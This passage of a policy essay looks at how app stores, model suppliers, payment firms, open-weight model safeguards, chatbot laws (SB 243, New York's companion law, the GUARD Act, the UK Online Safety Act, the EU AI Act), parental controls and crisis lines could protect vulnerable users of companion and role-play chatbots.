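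A larger removal followed in November 2026, when Apple took down Talkie, a companion app owned by the Chinese company MiniMax. The app had 11 million monthly users, according to Sorace (2026), *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*. It was rated for adults, but thousands of children had reportedly used it, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Apple acted after journalists asked about sexual messages to children. A week later, the app was still on Google Play, where it had been downloaded more than 50 million times.

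Apple's removal of Talkie mainly affects new users. *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the app still works on the web and on iPhones that already have it. Similarly, when the companion app Chai disappeared from both major app stores in 2023, people who had installed it could keep using it, and the iPhone version was back by late October, according to PiunikaWeb's *Chai AI no longer available on Android and iOS* (2023).

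App stores could probably do more good by setting conditions than by removing apps. Apple and Google could require a working crisis response and a real age check before they list a companion app, much as China's new rules require stores to check for a safety assessment. An app that met these conditions would be safer for everyone who moved to it, which would lower *c*.

The main objection is that two companies would then decide which lawful conversations adults can have on their phones. Strict conditions could also push role-play platforms to operate only on the web, which the app stores don't control. The stores also have no control over local models that people install on a computer from elsewhere.

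### Companies that supply models and payments

Many role-play platforms rent a model from another company, which can cut them off. OpenAI did this to Janitor AI in the summer of 2023. The platform had launched on 1 June and reached a million users in 17 days, many of them drawn by sexual role-play with ChatGPT's underlying models. OpenAI sent the platform's owners a cease-and-desist letter. The founder, Jan Zoltkowski, recalls in *How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Love the Bots* that the site lost access to OpenAI's models and that OpenAI disabled some users' own accounts.

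Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023) reports that some users then mourned their companions online, and some said it was hard to find another app they liked. Others opened their own developer accounts with OpenAI and connected them to Janitor AI, which cost up to 12 cents for every 750 words the model wrote. Someone who received 10,000 words a day would have paid up to $48 a month. One woman had been banned once and planned to open a new account if it happened again, using a phone number bought for less than a dollar.

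The platform also found a substitute. Zoltkowski began training an open-source model on the best of his users' conversations. By September 2023, he said Janitor AI had about 3 million users. Its help page *Proxy Error Messages* now includes instructions for people who connect DeepSeek's open-weight models through a hosting company called Chutes.

OpenAI cut off Janitor AI's access to its models, at least officially, but the site kept growing and now had a reason to use open-weight models. Users who moved to those models with it may have lost whatever protection OpenAI's training and monitoring had given them. They could have ended up somewhere worse, though, since Semafor reports that Janitor AI had volunteer moderators and banned sexual content involving minors. Without a comparison group, we can't rule out that the site would have grown faster early on if OpenAI had not cut it off.

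A supplier could instead let a platform keep the model only if it checks ages and responds properly to suicidal messages. That could work for the strongest hosted models, which platforms have reason to want. It would be harder with open-weight models, because a platform that dislikes one hosting company's terms can rent the same model from another. Hosting companies would also have to find out what their customers do with the models, perhaps by scanning conversations. Some of those conversations belong to novelists, researchers, or people who chose the service because it promised not to monitor them.

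Payment firms have influence over services that charge money. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, lost its card processor in May 2025 after reports that people used it to make sexual images of real people without consent. Users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. A one-person companion site that depends on subscriptions might not survive losing its card processor. But free services and downloaded models don't need payments. Card companies also decide which lawful adult businesses to drop without oversight from a court or regulator.

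Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face could leave unrestricted models out of search results, or ask people to confirm their age and read a warning before downloading one. These steps might deter someone in distress who is looking for such a model for the first time, though others could repost the files elsewhere. The steps would also inconvenience researchers who study altered models.

### Safeguards inside an open-weight model

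When someone runs a model alone, only its developer can protect them, and must do so before publishing the model. The most relevant safeguard is training the model to respond well to distress. OpenAI's published results for ChatGPT suggest that training can greatly improve replies about suicide, delusions and emotional reliance. A developer could train an open-weight model in a similar way, which would improve replies both for people who run it locally and for those who use it on any other platform.

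People usually alter models to remove refusals, so they would have less reason to alter a model that rarely refuses distressed users. But Goel and colleagues' tests on suicidal posts suggest that the protective behaviour may not survive the alteration. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model trained to question delusions still does so after someone has made it "uncensored".

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts related to biological weapons out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

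That result is strong for weapons knowledge, but it may not carry over to protecting vulnerable users. A developer could filter out detailed instructions for suicide. But flattery, guilt-tripping and agreement with delusions are ways of talking that a model can pick up from ordinary conversation, fiction and user feedback. A model also has to know a good deal about suicide and eating disorders to recognise them and respond sensibly, so a crude filter could make its replies worse.

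Free classifiers address the problem more directly. Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts messages and replies into hazard categories, which include suicide and self-harm but not emotional dependence or delusions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, instead applies whatever written policy it is given, so the maker of a companion app could write one that covers dependence. It is unclear how accurately the model would detect dependence, since a single affectionate message looks the same from a contented user as from one who has stopped seeing friends.

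A classifier on a home computer uses memory and slows replies, and the user can switch it off. It also needs a plan for responding to what it detects, such as the clinicians' instructions that Goel and colleagues tested. An app that included both would probably help the many people who never change the default settings.

The objection to all these safeguards is that they apply to everyone who uses the model. A novelist may need a cruel character, and a clinician who trains volunteers may want a model that plays a suicidal caller convincingly. Careful training can allow for such uses better than a fixed filter, but the model will still sometimes refuse legitimate requests. Many of the people it refuses will then look for an unrestricted version.

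### Who counts as the operator

By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots, according to JCOTS. Such laws can lower *c* by making smaller platforms adopt the same protections as large ones. Whether they do depends on whom they hold responsible when a platform uses someone else's model, or when a person uses a model without a platform.

| Law or bill | A role-play platform that uses another company's model | A person who runs a model alone |
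|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | The platform is the operator | No operator, though an app maker might count |
| New York's companion law | The platform is the operator | No operator, though an app maker might count |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | The platform is covered | An app maker or download site might count |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covered if users share characters with each other, and in some other cases | Not covered |
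| EU AI Act | The platform is normally the provider | Personal use is exempt, but an app maker has duties |

SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so it covers an operator even if another company trained the model. The operator must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and must refer people at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also block sexually explicit material and remind them every three hours to take a break. JCOTS reports that the industry won exemptions for smart speakers and video games while the bill was in progress, and that many groups withdrew their support.

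New York's law requires anyone who operates or provides an AI companion to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. It defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a continuing relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations. A downloaded model doesn't remember earlier conversations on its own, but a desktop app that adds memory and a "girlfriend" persona could fit the definition. The app's maker might then be responsible for conversations it cannot see.

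The GUARD Act, a bill before the US Senate, would go further by banning AI companions for minors and requiring age verification for adults who use them. It would apply to anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes available an AI chatbot. "Makes available" might include a website that distributes a ready-made companion app, though a file of model parameters is harder to call a chatbot. In August 2026, JCOTS listed the bill's status as introduced. By then the House had passed a milder bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources and break reminders.

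Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services rather than models. On platforms where users share content, the provider is whoever controls access to that part of the service. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers sites where people publish chatbots for others to use, as they do on most role-play platforms. A chatbot that only talks privately to one user, and neither searches the web nor produces pornography, could fall outside the Act. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau that the law was "not created to cover AI systems". She said Ofcom may be able to act if a chatbot encourages self-harm, but manipulative or addictive design is not illegal. In June 2026 the government was considering age limits for chatbots and curbs on such design.

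Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers an AI system under its own name is normally its provider, even if it uses somebody else's model. The Act bans systems that exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI. Makers of free, open-source apps must obey both rules. But neither rule requires a crisis response, and people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the Act.

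In principle, all these measures could apply to role-play platforms, but none imposes duties on a person running a model alone. JCOTS recommends that lawmakers define operators to include both developers and deployers, the companies that put models into products. This would give open-weight developers a reason to test how their models respond to distress. But a developer can't refer a user to a helpline if it never sees the conversation. If developers were liable for every later use, some might stop publishing models, which would hurt researchers and small companies. Lawmakers could avoid this by making developers responsible for testing before release and platforms responsible for crisis responses and age checks.

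Enforcement is the main weakness of these protections. State attorneys general are often short of staff and money, as JCOTS notes, and Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee such a law. A developer who builds a companion site in three weeks may live in another country and have almost no money to pay a fine. American laws may also face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects the right to hear speech as well as to speak. Courts have not settled whether this protection extends to chatbot output.

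### Parental controls and human help

Parents can set protections on the device, which no platform can do. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a "child flag", a setting that a parent turns on once to tell apps and websites that the user is a minor. Services with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. Ambrose, who writes for a US technology-policy think tank, prefers this to checking everyone's age because adults would not have to prove their age and chatbot companies would not collect more personal data.

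The flag could also cover some local models if the desktop or phone apps that run them checked for it. Ordinary parental controls can also stop a child from installing software. A teenager who manages their own computer can get around both, and a website abroad may ignore the flag or use it to find children. The flag is optional, so it doesn't protect children whose parents never turn it on. None of these measures protects young adults, and strict monitoring can harm a teenager whose parents are the source of the distress.

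People of any age can use human services such as crisis lines, whichever chatbot they use. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight US crisis centres. Callers were less suicidal by the end of the call, and those reached again within three weeks were less hopeless and in less psychological pain. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Only 35% of callers took part in the follow-up, and the study covers only people who were willing to phone.

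Many people who confide in a chatbot are not yet willing to call a helpline. Some would rather type than speak, and text services can help them. Others fear that the helpline will send the police. A helpline might reassure them by explaining plainly when it would involve anyone else, and a chatbot could pass on that explanation along with the number. Even an offline local app could do this, because the text takes up almost no space and the app can show it without anyone reading the conversation.
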